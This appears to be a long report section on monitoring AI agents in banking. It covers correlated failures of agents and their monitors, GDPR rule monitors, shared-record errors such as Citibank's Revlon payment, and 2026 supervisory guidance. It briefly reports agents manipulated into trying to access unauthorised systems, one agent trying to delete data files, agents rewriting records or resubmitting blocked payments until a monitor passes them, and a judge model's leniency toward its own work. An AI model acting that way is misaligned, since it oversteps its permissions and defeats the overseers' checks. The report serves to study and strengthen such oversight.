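Bhardwaj and colleagues certify a group of agents without assuming that they fail independently, by searching for the worst case that fits the measurements. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, assigns probabilities to these combinations to minimise the chance that all four succeed, while matching the measured rates within sampling error. The same method can find the highest rate at which a group of monitors could all miss the same problem, given their measured rates.

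On 717 tasks, measurements of single agents and pairs were enough to certify that all four agents succeed together at least 25% of the time. Adding measurements of groups of three raised the certified minimum to 41%. All four succeeded on 53% of the tasks. The certified figures are lower because they allow for sampling error and for every form of dependence that the measurements do not rule out.

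A statistical model of the dependence can give a higher figure, but that figure may be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two groups of three simulated agents. In both groups, each agent succeeded on 60% of tasks and each pair succeeded together on 46.5%. But all three agents succeeded together on 39% of tasks in one group and only 33% in the other. A standard model fitted to the single and pair results predicted 39% for both groups, because those results were the same in both.

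For the less reliable group, the model's lower limit should have been correct 95% of the time. It was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the model's uncertainty around a wrong estimate. A bank that trusted the model more because of the larger sample would have been more likely to overstate the group's reliability.

An ordinary confidence limit assumes that the bank chose the sample size in advance, so it isn't valid if the bank keeps checking the results and stops the test as soon as they look good enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a running score that remains valid whenever the bank stops. Suppose the bank wants to show that its monitors together catch more than 80% of the agent's errors. The score starts at 1. For each verified error, the bank multiplies the score by 1.125 if at least one monitor caught the error, and halves the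 score if all of them missed it. When the score reaches 20, the bank can issue the certificate. This takes at least 26 verified errors, and more if the monitors miss any.

If the true catch rate is exactly 80%, the score doesn't rise on average, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20. This bound holds even if the errors aren't independent, as long as the probability of catching the next one, given the earlier results, never exceeds 80%. In simulations with an 80% catch rate, 4.7% of test sequences wrongly produced a certificate.

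Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the task types, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced it. An unannounced model change, like the one from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, would therefore invalidate a bank's certificate even if nobody at the bank noticed.

### Rules that follow consent through a conversation

Yang's rules and judges made different errors, but a product described as rule-based may run on a language model. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three "rule-based" checks on an agent's tool calls. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also generated the test scenarios and graded the results. The agent in the paper's most detailed test ran on Claude Opus 4.5, from the same model family.

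Without the checks, that agent had failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With them, it succeeded in 30 of those 151, so 80% of the failures remained. The checks wrongly blocked only 2 of the 429 scenarios it had passed. They may also have detected some of the remaining failures that the agent then failed to correct. A bank that buys a rule-based monitor should ask whether it uses a language model to determine when a rule applies.

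For *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Kahani, Barati and Addae built a monitor that uses fixed rules to enforce four requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The monitor keeps a record of the whole conversation because whether an action is lawful can depend on something that happened earlier.

| Requirement | What the monitor blocks |
|---|---|
| Consent | Using personal data for marketing before the customer has agreed to it |
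| Purpose limitation | Using data for a purpose the firm has not declared, such as an export to an analytics system |
| Data minimisation | Including data that the task does not need, such as a date of birth for a refund |
| Erasure | Disclosing a customer's data after the customer has asked the firm to delete it |

In one example, a customer of an online shop claims to have agreed to marketing the day before and asks the agent to sign them up. The agent prepares a marketing email, but the monitor finds no earlier consent and blocks the email. The customer's claim has no effect because only the shop's consent system can record consent. Claude Code's monitor, by contrast, often wrongly concluded that a user had consented. A rule can avoid that mistake when a firm records consent in a fixed form, but a rule could not decide what "clean up the PR" permits.

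Kahani and colleagues also tested an agent that opens bank accounts and so legitimately needs a customer's address, date of birth and identity number. A simple filter for sensitive data blocked 98% of ordinary requests but let through every attempt to use the data for marketing without consent. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, raised no false alarms in this case but also let through all of these attempts. Both tools checked each message or action separately, so they could not detect whether the customer had consented.

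The new monitor blocked every violation and raised no false alarms when it received a correct label for each piece of personal data. This shows that the rules work as designed, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform at a bank, where software called an extractor would have to find and label personal data in free text. If the extractor misses an email address, the monitor may not detect that the agent is using personal data.

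Kahani and colleagues randomly removed labels and measured how often the monitors missed violations in conversations where the agent had committed one. With 10% of labels removed, the monitor for the bank agent missed 10% of consent violations. With half removed, it missed 53%. Adding incorrect labels at a rate of 10% produced false alarms in up to 16% of harmless conversations, depending on the agent. A real extractor may overlook the same unusual format every time, which random removal does not reproduce.

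The researchers wrote the rules in three programming languages, and all three versions gave the same results on every conversation they compared. This is good evidence against coding errors. But all three versions received the same labels, so any label the extractor missed would be missing from all of them.

The rules are also only one reading of the law. A language model given the text of the GDPR, but not the rules, agreed with the researchers' classification of 88% of violations overall and 71% of those involving consent. A bank's lawyers would have to settle such disagreements before its developers could write the rules. The bank would also have to keep its consent records accurate, because the monitor will allow a marketing email if someone has recorded consent that the customer never gave.

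## Payment checks that rely on the same record

In August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent a group of lenders about $894 million, although three people had approved the transaction. All three relied on the same program entry and misunderstood it in the same way. A bank that uses an AI agent to pay invoices can repeat this mistake if every monitor reads only the invoice. Adding more such monitors does little, but one check against a separate record can stop most of the errors.

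### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what went wrong, based largely on the trial judge's findings. A few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon had to pay them interest up to the day of the exchange. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the lenders and sent Citibank $7.8 million for this. The loan itself was not due for another three years.

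In Flexcube, Citibank's loan program, the easiest way to carry out the exchange, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. By default, Flexcube sent every payment out by wire, so the employee had to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. According to the manual, this meant entering the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL.

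Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, a maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it and an approver gave final consent. The maker and the checker worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough, so the maker filled in only that field. The checker found what he expected, and the approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

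Flexcube then showed the checker a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not include an amount. The checker knew the interest was supposed to leave, so he clicked yes to continue, and Flexcube sent out the interest together with $894 million of Citibank's own money. The maker later collected screenshots that listed both sums under "Amount Paid", but he assumed the larger one was the transfer to the wash account.

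All three may have been paying attention. The checker and the approver compared the entry with what they believed the program required, and it matched. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved it too.

At about nine the next morning, the checker opened a different program, which compared the payments the bank had expected the day before with the money that had actually moved. He quickly found the missing principal. He still misunderstood the three fields, and he and the approver first assumed that Flexcube had malfunctioned, but now he was reading a different record. Citibank began asking the lenders for the money at about 2:25 p.m.

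Citibank had two records that could have exposed the error before any money left. Revlon had sent only enough for the interest, and the notices Citibank sent to the lenders shortly before the payments mentioned only interest. A rule that compared the outgoing total with either record would have found a difference of $894 million. Early the next morning, a fund administrator working for one of the lenders' managers made such a comparison and was surprised that Citibank's notice did not mention the repayment.

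Managers representing about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten others refused to return about $500 million. Revlon's finances were so poor that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, which made full repayment a windfall for the lenders. The trial judge ruled in 2021 that the ten could keep the money, partly because each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it and, in his view, had no notice of the mistake. In September 2022 the appeals court vacated that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the managers did have notice and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. The morning check had found the error within 15 hours, but by then Citibank could no longer simply reverse the payments.

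In April 2024 Citibank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official who checked the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after it was posted. Citibank reversed it several hours later. A simple limit on the amount would also have stopped it. Errors this large become public because they are unusual, so the two cases don't show how often approvals fail. But in both cases, people who reviewed the transaction missed an error that became obvious to someone who looked at where the money was.

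### Segregation of duties

Citibank's procedure was a form of segregation of duties, an old principle of financial control under which no single employee can handle a purchase and its payment from start to finish. One employee might add suppliers to the firm's records, another order goods, a third record deliveries and a fourth approve invoices. An employee who wants to pay an invented supplier then needs a colleague's help, and a colleague has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

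The principle requires more than one person to handle a payment, which protects well against a single dishonest employee and against slips that a colleague would notice, but less well against a mistake that everyone makes. At Citibank, three people from two companies were involved, but they all relied on the same source of evidence.

Duties are separated for an AI agent by limiting its permissions. An agent that pays invoices needs to read the supplier record, the purchase order and the delivery record, but it shouldn't be able to change them. If it can edit the supplier record and finds that the account number there differs from the one on an invoice, it may assume the record is outdated and "correct" it. A monitor that later compares the record with the invoice will find that they match.

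A firm can also assign ordering, receiving and paying to three separate agents. If each has only the permissions for its own job, no agent can alter all the records. But three copies of one model would still make many of the same errors.

Employees who work with the agent need similar limits. Someone who can both change a supplier's bank details and release a payment that the monitor has held can bypass the check without anyone else's help, whether through fraud or haste.

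### The three-way match

Accounts departments have long used a second control that does rely on separate evidence. Before paying an invoice, they compare it with the purchase order and the goods receipt, the firm's own record of what arrived. If a firm orders 100 chairs at €48 each, for example, they check that the invoice matches that order and that the chairs billed for have arrived.

| Record | Who creates it | What it contains |
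|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The firm's buyer | 100 chairs at €48 |
| Goods receipt | The firm's warehouse | 90 chairs delivered |
| Invoice | The supplier | 100 chairs, €4,800 |

The order gives the price and the receipt gives the quantity, so they support a payment of 90 × €48, or €4,320. The software holds the invoice until somebody explains the other €480.

Suppose an agent proposes to pay €4,800 and three LLM judges check the proposal against the invoice. The judges can confirm that 100 times 48 is 4,800, that the supplier's name is right and that the agent copied the total correctly, but however capable they are, they cannot discover from the invoice that ten chairs are missing. The table compares this arrangement with three simpler monitors that each read a different record.

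| Error | Three monitors that read the invoice | Monitor that reads the purchase order | Monitor that reads the goods receipt | Monitor that reads the supplier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the total | Can detect it | Can detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| The supplier charges more than the agreed price | Cannot detect it | Can detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
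| Some goods never arrived | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Can detect it | Cannot detect it |
| The invoice has the wrong bank details | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Can detect it |

The monitors that read the invoice can still catch the misread totals in the first row, which may well be the agent's most common error. A bank that already has one such monitor should compare the benefit of adding a second with the benefit of getting access to a new record. Connecting a monitor to a warehouse system takes more work than calling another model, which may be why firms are tempted to call another model instead.

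The match also has gaps. Firms usually accept small differences, because prices get rounded and delivery costs vary. If the tolerance is 2%, a supplier could add €96 to every €4,800 invoice without failing the check. A consultant's work produces no goods receipt, so the evidence is often a manager's recollection of the work. Rent and electricity bills may have no purchase order at all.

Bank details are the most dangerous gap in the three-way match. A purchase order and a goods receipt normally don't contain the supplier's account number, so a genuine invoice with the wrong account number can still pass. The firm needs to check the number against a fourth record, the supplier's entry in the firm's own files.

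### Wrong bank details on one invoice in 1,000

Suppose 1 invoice in 1,000 has the wrong bank details. Out of a million invoices, 1,000 would send money to the wrong account. The agent copies each account number correctly into the payment. A monitor that compares the payment with the invoice finds that they match, so the check doesn't help the bank detect the wrong details.

The monitor may still stop a few of these invoices because of another oddity, such as an unfamiliar layout. Suppose it stops 2% of 1,000 invoices. If three monitors flag the same oddities, they also stop 2%, and 980 wrong payments go out. At best, each monitor stops a different 2%, for a total of 6%, and 940 wrong payments still go out.

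A check against a separate supplier record does much better. If it misses 5% of the wrong account numbers, 50 wrong payments go out:

**1/1,000 × 5% = 1 in 20,000 invoices**

| Checks on the account number | Conditional miss rate for this error | Wrong payments per million invoices |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor that reads the invoice | 98% | 980 |
| Three monitors that read the invoice | 94 to 98% | 940 to 980 |
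| One comparison with a separate supplier record | 5% | 50 |

A test on misread totals would not reveal this weakness, because monitors can catch those errors from the invoice itself. The three monitors could do very well on such a test and still approve nearly every wrong account number.

The comparison with the supplier record is a simple rule, so the 5% would come mainly from errors in the record and mistakes by the people handling payments. Someone may have entered a wrong number months earlier, or an employee may release a held payment without confirming the new details.

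The rule also raises false alarms, because suppliers do change banks. If 1% of correct invoices carry a genuine new account number, the rule puts 9,990 correct payments on hold along with the 950 wrong ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false. An employee who has to clear thousands of these will look for the quickest method, which is to copy the account number from the invoice into the supplier record and run the check again. The payment then passes.

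### Records copied from one another

Once somebody has copied the number, the bank's two records come from the same source, even though they are in separate systems. The comparison then misses every error whose false details have also reached the supplier record, plus 5% of the rest. If this copying happens in 5% of cases, wrong payments nearly double, from 50 to about 98 per million invoices. If it happens in 30% of cases, they rise to 335 per million, or about 1 in 3,000. A better comparison rule could then stop at most 35 of those 335 payments, because the records agree for the other 300.

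Copying also happens when no one takes a shortcut. When a firm buys from a supplier for the first time, an employee or the agent itself may create the supplier record from the first invoice. If that invoice has the wrong account number, every later payment will match the wrong number. Some employees order by telephone and write the purchase order only when the invoice arrives, using the invoice's prices, so an overcharge appears in both documents.

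A goods receipt can look independent of the supplier's invoice when it isn't. Suppose a supplier bills for 100 chairs but delivers 90. If a warehouse employee counts the chairs and records 90, the firm has its own evidence. But a busy employee may copy the 100 from the supplier's delivery note, and then the figures on the invoice and the receipt both come from the supplier. Similarly, the valuation group at JPMorgan worked from the traders' own marks, and two dose programs in a clinic can agree when both use the wrong patient's scan.

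Two databases can also get their data from the same source. Suppose the payment system and the monitor each keep a supplier list, and both lists update overnight from one purchasing program. The lists may have different names and owners, but an error in the purchasing program will be in both by morning.

To test whether a payment check relies on the same record, a bank can submit an invoice with a changed account number in a copy of its systems, let the agent and employees process it as usual, and see which other records change. If the supplier record changes to the new number before the invoice is compared with it, the comparison is not a separate check. The bank should repeat the test with a new supplier, because it may protect existing records but still create new ones from invoices.

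A rule can compare each invoice with the supplier record as it stood before the invoice arrived, so a later "correction" to the record can't affect the result. It can also hold the first payment after any change until an employee confirms the new details by calling a number the firm already had. A number printed on the invoice would not be an independent check, because it comes from the same document as the account number. This hold would delay payment to some genuine suppliers, but only once for each change.

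### Counting votes and counting sources

When monitors disagree, the bank needs a rule for combining their verdicts. A majority vote can fail when several monitors share a source, because they can all make the same error and outvote the one monitor that is right.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan in November 2008 after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the flight computers use them to prevent a stall. David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, trace the fault to a single high-pressure rinse three days earlier, which let water into the sensors because the required covers were not used. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, and because they agreed, the automatic protection did not trigger when the crew slowed the aircraft to test it. Airspeed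 offered another check, since it fell from 167 to 99 knots while the two readings did not change. The third sensor still worked and set off a stall warning, but the crew, who were testing at a low altitude and without suitable training, lost control, and all seven people on board died. On another flight, by a closely related A321, two stuck sensors led the voting logic to discard the only valid reading, as Pen Test Partners describe. A US rule summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation requires this aircraft family to have computers that are better at detecting several blocked sensors at once.

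The bank's equivalent would be a panel of nine monitors, seven of which read the invoice. If the invoice has the wrong account number, those seven approve the payment and outvote the two that read other records. Adding two more monitors that read the invoice would enlarge the majority but provide no new information about the correct account number.

The bank can count sources instead of votes, and pay only if the approving monitors have read at least two separate records between them. The seven invoice readers then count as one source, however many of them approve. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that requiring approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at equal safety.

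The number of approvals to require is a separate choice. Suppose three monitors each check the account number against a different source (the invoice, the supplier record or the supplier's online portal), and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct payments. If these mistakes are independent, requiring all three approvals would hold 14.3% of correct payments, while requiring any two would hold 0.7%.

The two-source rule is more convenient than requiring all three monitors to approve, but it lets more errors through. When an invoice has wrong bank details, the monitor that reads it approves, so the payment goes out if either of the other two also approves. If each of those two independently misses 5% of wrong details, 9.75% of these errors get through, compared with 0.25% if all three must approve.

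In this example, the two-source rule is also weaker than giving the supplier record a veto, which would let through at most 5%. A bank might therefore approve a small payment to a long-standing supplier when any two sources match, but require a match with the supplier record before sending a large sum it could not recall. The veto makes sense only if the supplier record is reliable, because every outdated entry would stop a correct payment.

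### Answers supported by an outdated document

The same problem arises when an agent answers questions from a firm's documents. The agent retrieves a few passages that seem relevant and writes an answer based on them. A checker, usually an LLM judge, then breaks the answer into individual statements and looks for a passage that supports each one. Developers often call this a groundedness or faithfulness check.

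The check is useful because language models sometimes add details that don't appear in any document. Suppose a customer asks a bank what an international transfer costs, and the bank's price list gives a fee of €15. If the agent answers €12, the checker can block the answer because no passage contains that figure.

But suppose the bank raised the fee to €20 in July and left the old price list in the collection. The agent retrieves the old list and answers €15. The checker reads the same passage, finds €15 and approves the answer, which is wrong even though the passage fully supports it. A second checker from another model family would also approve it, and so would a careful employee who saw only that passage.

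Suppose that in 10,000 answers, 200 contain an invented detail and 300 repeat something from an outdated document. A checker that misses 10% of invented details and all of the outdated information lets through 320 of the 500 errors, a conditional miss rate of 64%. If the bank halves the checker's miss rate for invented details, 310 errors still get through. If it instead keeps the same checker and removes enough outdated documents to cut the 300 errors to 100, 120 errors get through.

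The outdated price list can also cause false alarms. If the agent looks up the current fee in the payment system and correctly answers €20, a checker that has only the old list will find no support for that figure and may block the answer.

Letting the checker run its own search is a partial remedy. If the collection contains both the old and the new price list and the agent retrieved the old one, the checker may find the new one and notice the conflict. But if only the old list is there, a second search will find it again. The number of supporting documents can also mislead, because the fee in a help page, a staff handbook and a branch leaflet may come from the same old price list, which makes the three documents a single source.

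A more reliable check would compare the €15 with the fee table that the payment system uses to charge customers. This works for fees, interest rates and other facts that the firm keeps in a structured form. In a hospital, a monitor could compare a recommended dose with the pharmacy's current list instead of the guideline the agent retrieved, as long as the pharmacy did not copy its list from that guideline.

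Many policies exist only as text, with no table to check them against. The firm can record each document's effective date, reviewer and review deadline, and use a rule to keep expired documents out of the search. The rule depends on somebody entering the dates, so it will miss a policy that changes before its review date if nobody updates the document.

The firm can also underestimate how many errors such a checker misses. Test sets for document-support checks often label an answer as correct if the supplied passages support it. By that standard, all 300 outdated answers in the example would count as correct, and the bank would report a miss rate of 10% instead of 64%. To find the actual miss rate, its graders have to check each answer against a record that neither the agent nor the checker used.

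## What financial supervisors ask for in 2026

Financial supervisors want firms to test their AI agents and keep people responsible for them, but most of what they published in 2026 is voluntary guidance. It deals mainly with organisational independence, such as having people other than the developers test a system. It contains much less about independence of design and evidence, although an agent and its monitor often fail together because they share a model or a record. The guidance on models that US bank supervisors issued in April 2026 does not cover generative AI or agents.

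### Effective challenge in the United States

For fifteen years, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It described how a bank should protect itself against models that are wrong or misused. The bank had to validate each model in three ways: examine whether the design suited the purpose, monitor the model in use, and compare its results with what later happened, as in back-testing a value-at-risk model.

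SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective people who have an incentive to look for a model's weaknesses, the knowledge to find them and enough influence to get them corrected. The guidance was already in force in January 2012, when JPMorgan approved the risk model with the wrong divisor. The model didn't get an effective challenge, even though the bank had a separate review group.

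On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with what the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes as a more flexible, principles-based approach. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as *SR 26-2* (2026). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* reports that the guidance keeps the three parts of validation but is more flexible about organisational independence.

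The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. They also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance still applies to other kinds of AI model.

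| System | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent | No, because it is agentic AI |
| Rule layer that compares account numbers | No, because it applies fixed rules |
| Statistical model that scores payments for unusual patterns | Yes |
| LLM judge | Apparently not, because it runs on generative AI |

If the bank replaces its statistical model with an LLM judge, the guidance no longer covers its monitor, even though the judge is probably harder to validate.

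The bank is still responsible for controlling the excluded systems. The guidance leaves the choice of suitable controls to the bank's own risk management, according to a passage quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI. The agencies also planned to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, but had not yet done so on 9 July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

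Many banks will buy their monitors from a vendor. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the principles of model risk management still apply to vendor models within the guidance's scope, even when a bank can't validate the model or get information from its developer. If a vendor adapts a model to the bank's needs, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the changes. A bank that buys an LLM judge could reasonably do the same, even though the guidance doesn't cover the judge.

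### Validating the monitor

Banks already had some experience validating monitors, because many use models to find signs of money laundering in customers' payments. In 2021 the US agencies published a statement on how model guidance applied to these systems. It covered which systems count as models, how to avoid duplicate testing and how quickly a bank could update its systems. Orrick reports that the agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026 without replacing it.

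The three parts of validation also work well for an LLM judge. Examining the design can reveal a weakness before testing. For example, a judge that reads only the invoice can't detect that ten chairs never arrived. Monitoring in use would include recording which model version produced each verdict. The bank measures the conditional miss rate in the third part, when it compares results with outcomes.

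That comparison needs correct answers. If the bank gets them from another language model, that model needs validating too. Suppose the judge passes 40 of the agent's 200 wrong payments, and the grading model also passes 20 of those 40. Even if the grading model is right about everything else, it finds only 180 errors, of which the judge missed 20. The bank would report a miss rate of 11% instead of 20%. A third model that graded the second could have the same problem. The bank therefore has to compare at least a sample of payments with evidence that no model produced, such as a warehouse count or a call to the supplier.

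A bank can also use the three conditions for effective challenge (incentives, competence and influence) to assess an LLM judge. A judge has no salary or bonus, but GPT-5 is lenient towards its own programs, and this bias has much the same effect as a bad incentive. The bank can measure the judge's competence by its miss rate and false alarm rate on the work of the agent it monitors. The judge's influence depends on whether it can hold a payment or can only add an entry to a screen that nobody monitors.

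### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and published the final text on 15 October. Four of the twelve practices cover the governance of the whole firm, and the other eight cover managing an AI system from selection to use. They are voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The law firm Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence national supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), so examiners may ask banks about them.

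The draft is clearest about organisational independence. It says it is essential that audit, risk management and testing stay separate from the development teams, and that the people who do this work have the skill and power to challenge. After deployment, a firm should give responsibility for monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the system.

The draft includes advice on benchmarking, which means comparing a system's output with another system's. The FSB considers this most helpful when the other system uses different data or methods.

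A bank that compares an agent's outputs with a second system's could easily misread frequent disagreement as a bad sign. Suppose each system gets 200 of 10,000 payments wrong. If both read the invoice, they might make the same mistake on 60 payments and err separately on the rest, so they would disagree on 280. By investigating all of these, the bank would find 140 of the agent's errors and estimate its error rate at 1.4% instead of 2%. If the second system reads the purchase order and makes only 10 of the same mistakes, the two would disagree on 380 payments. The bank would then find 190 of the agent's errors and estimate the rate at 1.9%, which is much closer.

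The FSB suggests benchmarking "where appropriate", mainly to evaluate an AI system's performance. It does not extend the advice to a monitor that approves or blocks individual actions. The same reasoning applies there, and more urgently, because a mistake shared by the agent and its monitor can send money to the wrong account.

### Testing performance

Under the draft, firms should evaluate several aspects of performance and decide beforehand which results are acceptable, so that a team can't justify a disappointing miss rate after seeing it. For an agent, the evaluation has to cover its actions as well as its result, because it might pay the right amount to the right supplier after looking through the files of customers unrelated to the invoice.

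DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents before relying on them. The testers manipulated agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A test that checked only whether the agents' final answers were correct could have missed both.

In one of the draft's case studies, a large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the older, non-AI model. In testing, the new model was not consistently better, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use, so the bank postponed it and kept the old model. A bank that wants to replace a rule layer with an LLM judge should run the same kind of comparison on the agent's own errors, because it can't assume that the newer monitor will catch more of them.

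The draft also lists stability, which is whether a system gives the same result when a task is repeated. This matters particularly for a monitor if the agent can try again after a refusal. Suppose an LLM judge blocks a certain wrong payment nine times out of ten, and each verdict is independent of the last. If the agent submits the payment three times, the judge has a 27% chance of passing it at least once. A test that shows each payment to the judge only once would report a miss rate of 10%. The bank can avoid the problem by keeping a blocked payment on hold until a person or a different check clears it.

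### AI that monitors AI

The FSB accepts in its draft that people can't watch every decision of many agents in real time. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can make a mistake in any of them, so effective monitoring may require another AI agent. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB calls this "AI as a judge".

A simple calculation supports the FSB's concern. If an agent takes 300 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one mistake in 26% of its tasks. An employee who spent ten seconds on each step would need 50 minutes to check one task. An AI monitor could check every step instead, but it would need a very low false alarm rate. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of correct steps, again independently, it will interrupt 78% of the tasks that contain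 no mistakes. A bank will probably have to limit blocking to the few steps that matter most and record the others for later review.

Under the draft, the firm and its staff remain ultimately accountable to the supervisor, even where machines do most of the monitoring. Assigning accountability doesn't help a bank choose a monitor whose errors differ from the agent's.

The FSB warns that if many firms rely on the same models and data, they may worsen a market crisis by all selling at once. The draft does not apply this reasoning to an agent and its monitor inside one bank, where shared errors also come from relying on the same models and data.

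The draft also advises firms to document each system's underlying model and its dependencies on other systems and vendors, which would help a bank find such links. Some large banks already keep a central inventory of these dependencies, while some banks with less AI use a spreadsheet. A bank that listed both its monitors and its agents in the inventory could look up which pairs share a model. The bank would need to update the entries regularly because, according to the draft, a vendor may replace the model inside its product without adequate notice.

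Chipo P, who replied to the consultation as an individual, wrote that the draft had overlooked a related risk, namely that firms would use AI to carry out the twelve practices, for instance by having one language model write the risk assessment of another. The reply lists invented content in audit reports, regulatory submissions and court filings, all of it "discovered by external parties rather than by the institutions that produced them". In one example, a large law firm reported itself to its regulator after twice submitting legal authorities in court that an AI system had made up, and the letter of correction also contained invented material.

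These examples can't show how often firms catch such errors themselves, because errors they correct before sending a document rarely become public. But the letter of correction illustrates how a check can repeat the original fault.

CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final text, citing the feedback and firms' growing interest in the technology. The changes CNA describes concern human approval and the nature of agents. DIGIT adds documentation, transparency and third-party risks to the revised areas. Neither account mentions a recommendation that an agent and its monitor should use different models or sources.

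### Why agents are not synthetic employees

In its draft, the FSB advised firms to adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped this advice from the final text and now tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees had some value, because an agent, like a bank employee, needs a defined job, limited permissions and a named manager. In its reply to the consultation, JPMorgan Chase described how a firm can trace an agent's actions and detect when the agent uses resources outside its authority.

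Many controls on employees rely on facts about people that don't hold for agents. Segregation of duties, for example, works partly because a colleague who helped with a fraud would risk dismissal, but a second copy of the same model would not. An employee who passed a test last month is also much the same person today, but the final FSB report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank that connects its invoice agent to a second payment system should therefore retest the agent and its monitor, even if it hasn't changed either model.

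### When a person has to approve

The final text asks firms to set clear conditions under which an agent must seek human approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses. The draft had already suggested human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value.

The choice of condition determines which errors a person sees. One option in the draft is for people to step in when an AI system reports low confidence in its output. Suppose the bank's agent reports low confidence on 60 of its 200 wrong payments. The other 140 go ahead without approval, so this condition has a conditional miss rate of 70% before any employee has looked at a payment. It works badly for errors that give the agent no sign of a problem, such as a clearly printed but false account number. An amount above €10,000 or a recent change to the supplier's bank details would be a better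 condition, because neither depends on the agent's assessment of its own work.

According to the FSB, human oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Its draft recommends that firms investigate employees who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them.

An approval rate alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is checking payments carefully. If the agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its payments. A batch of 50 payments has a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a careful reviewer and one who reads nothing could both approve all 50. The bank can tell them apart by adding ten payments it knows are wrong, with a safeguard that stops the money from being sent. The reviewer who reads nothing will approve all ten, while one who normally catches 80% of errors would almost certainly stop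 several.

The draft also recommends rewarding the quality of employees' oversight decisions. Banks often measure how many cases an employee closes in an hour, which encourages quick approval. How well the employee catches planted errors would be a better basis for rewards.

### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its findings on 19 October 2026 as *AI in financial services*. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA did not propose new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the publication contains 20 short case studies and that the FCA calls its examples "illustrative, non-exhaustive". But the rules behind them are binding, so a bank whose monitor repeatedly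 lets through misleading replies to customers could breach the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for consumers.

Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving their uses of AI. Others deployed a system before deciding who was responsible for it, so nobody had a clear way to escalate a problem. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. One firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

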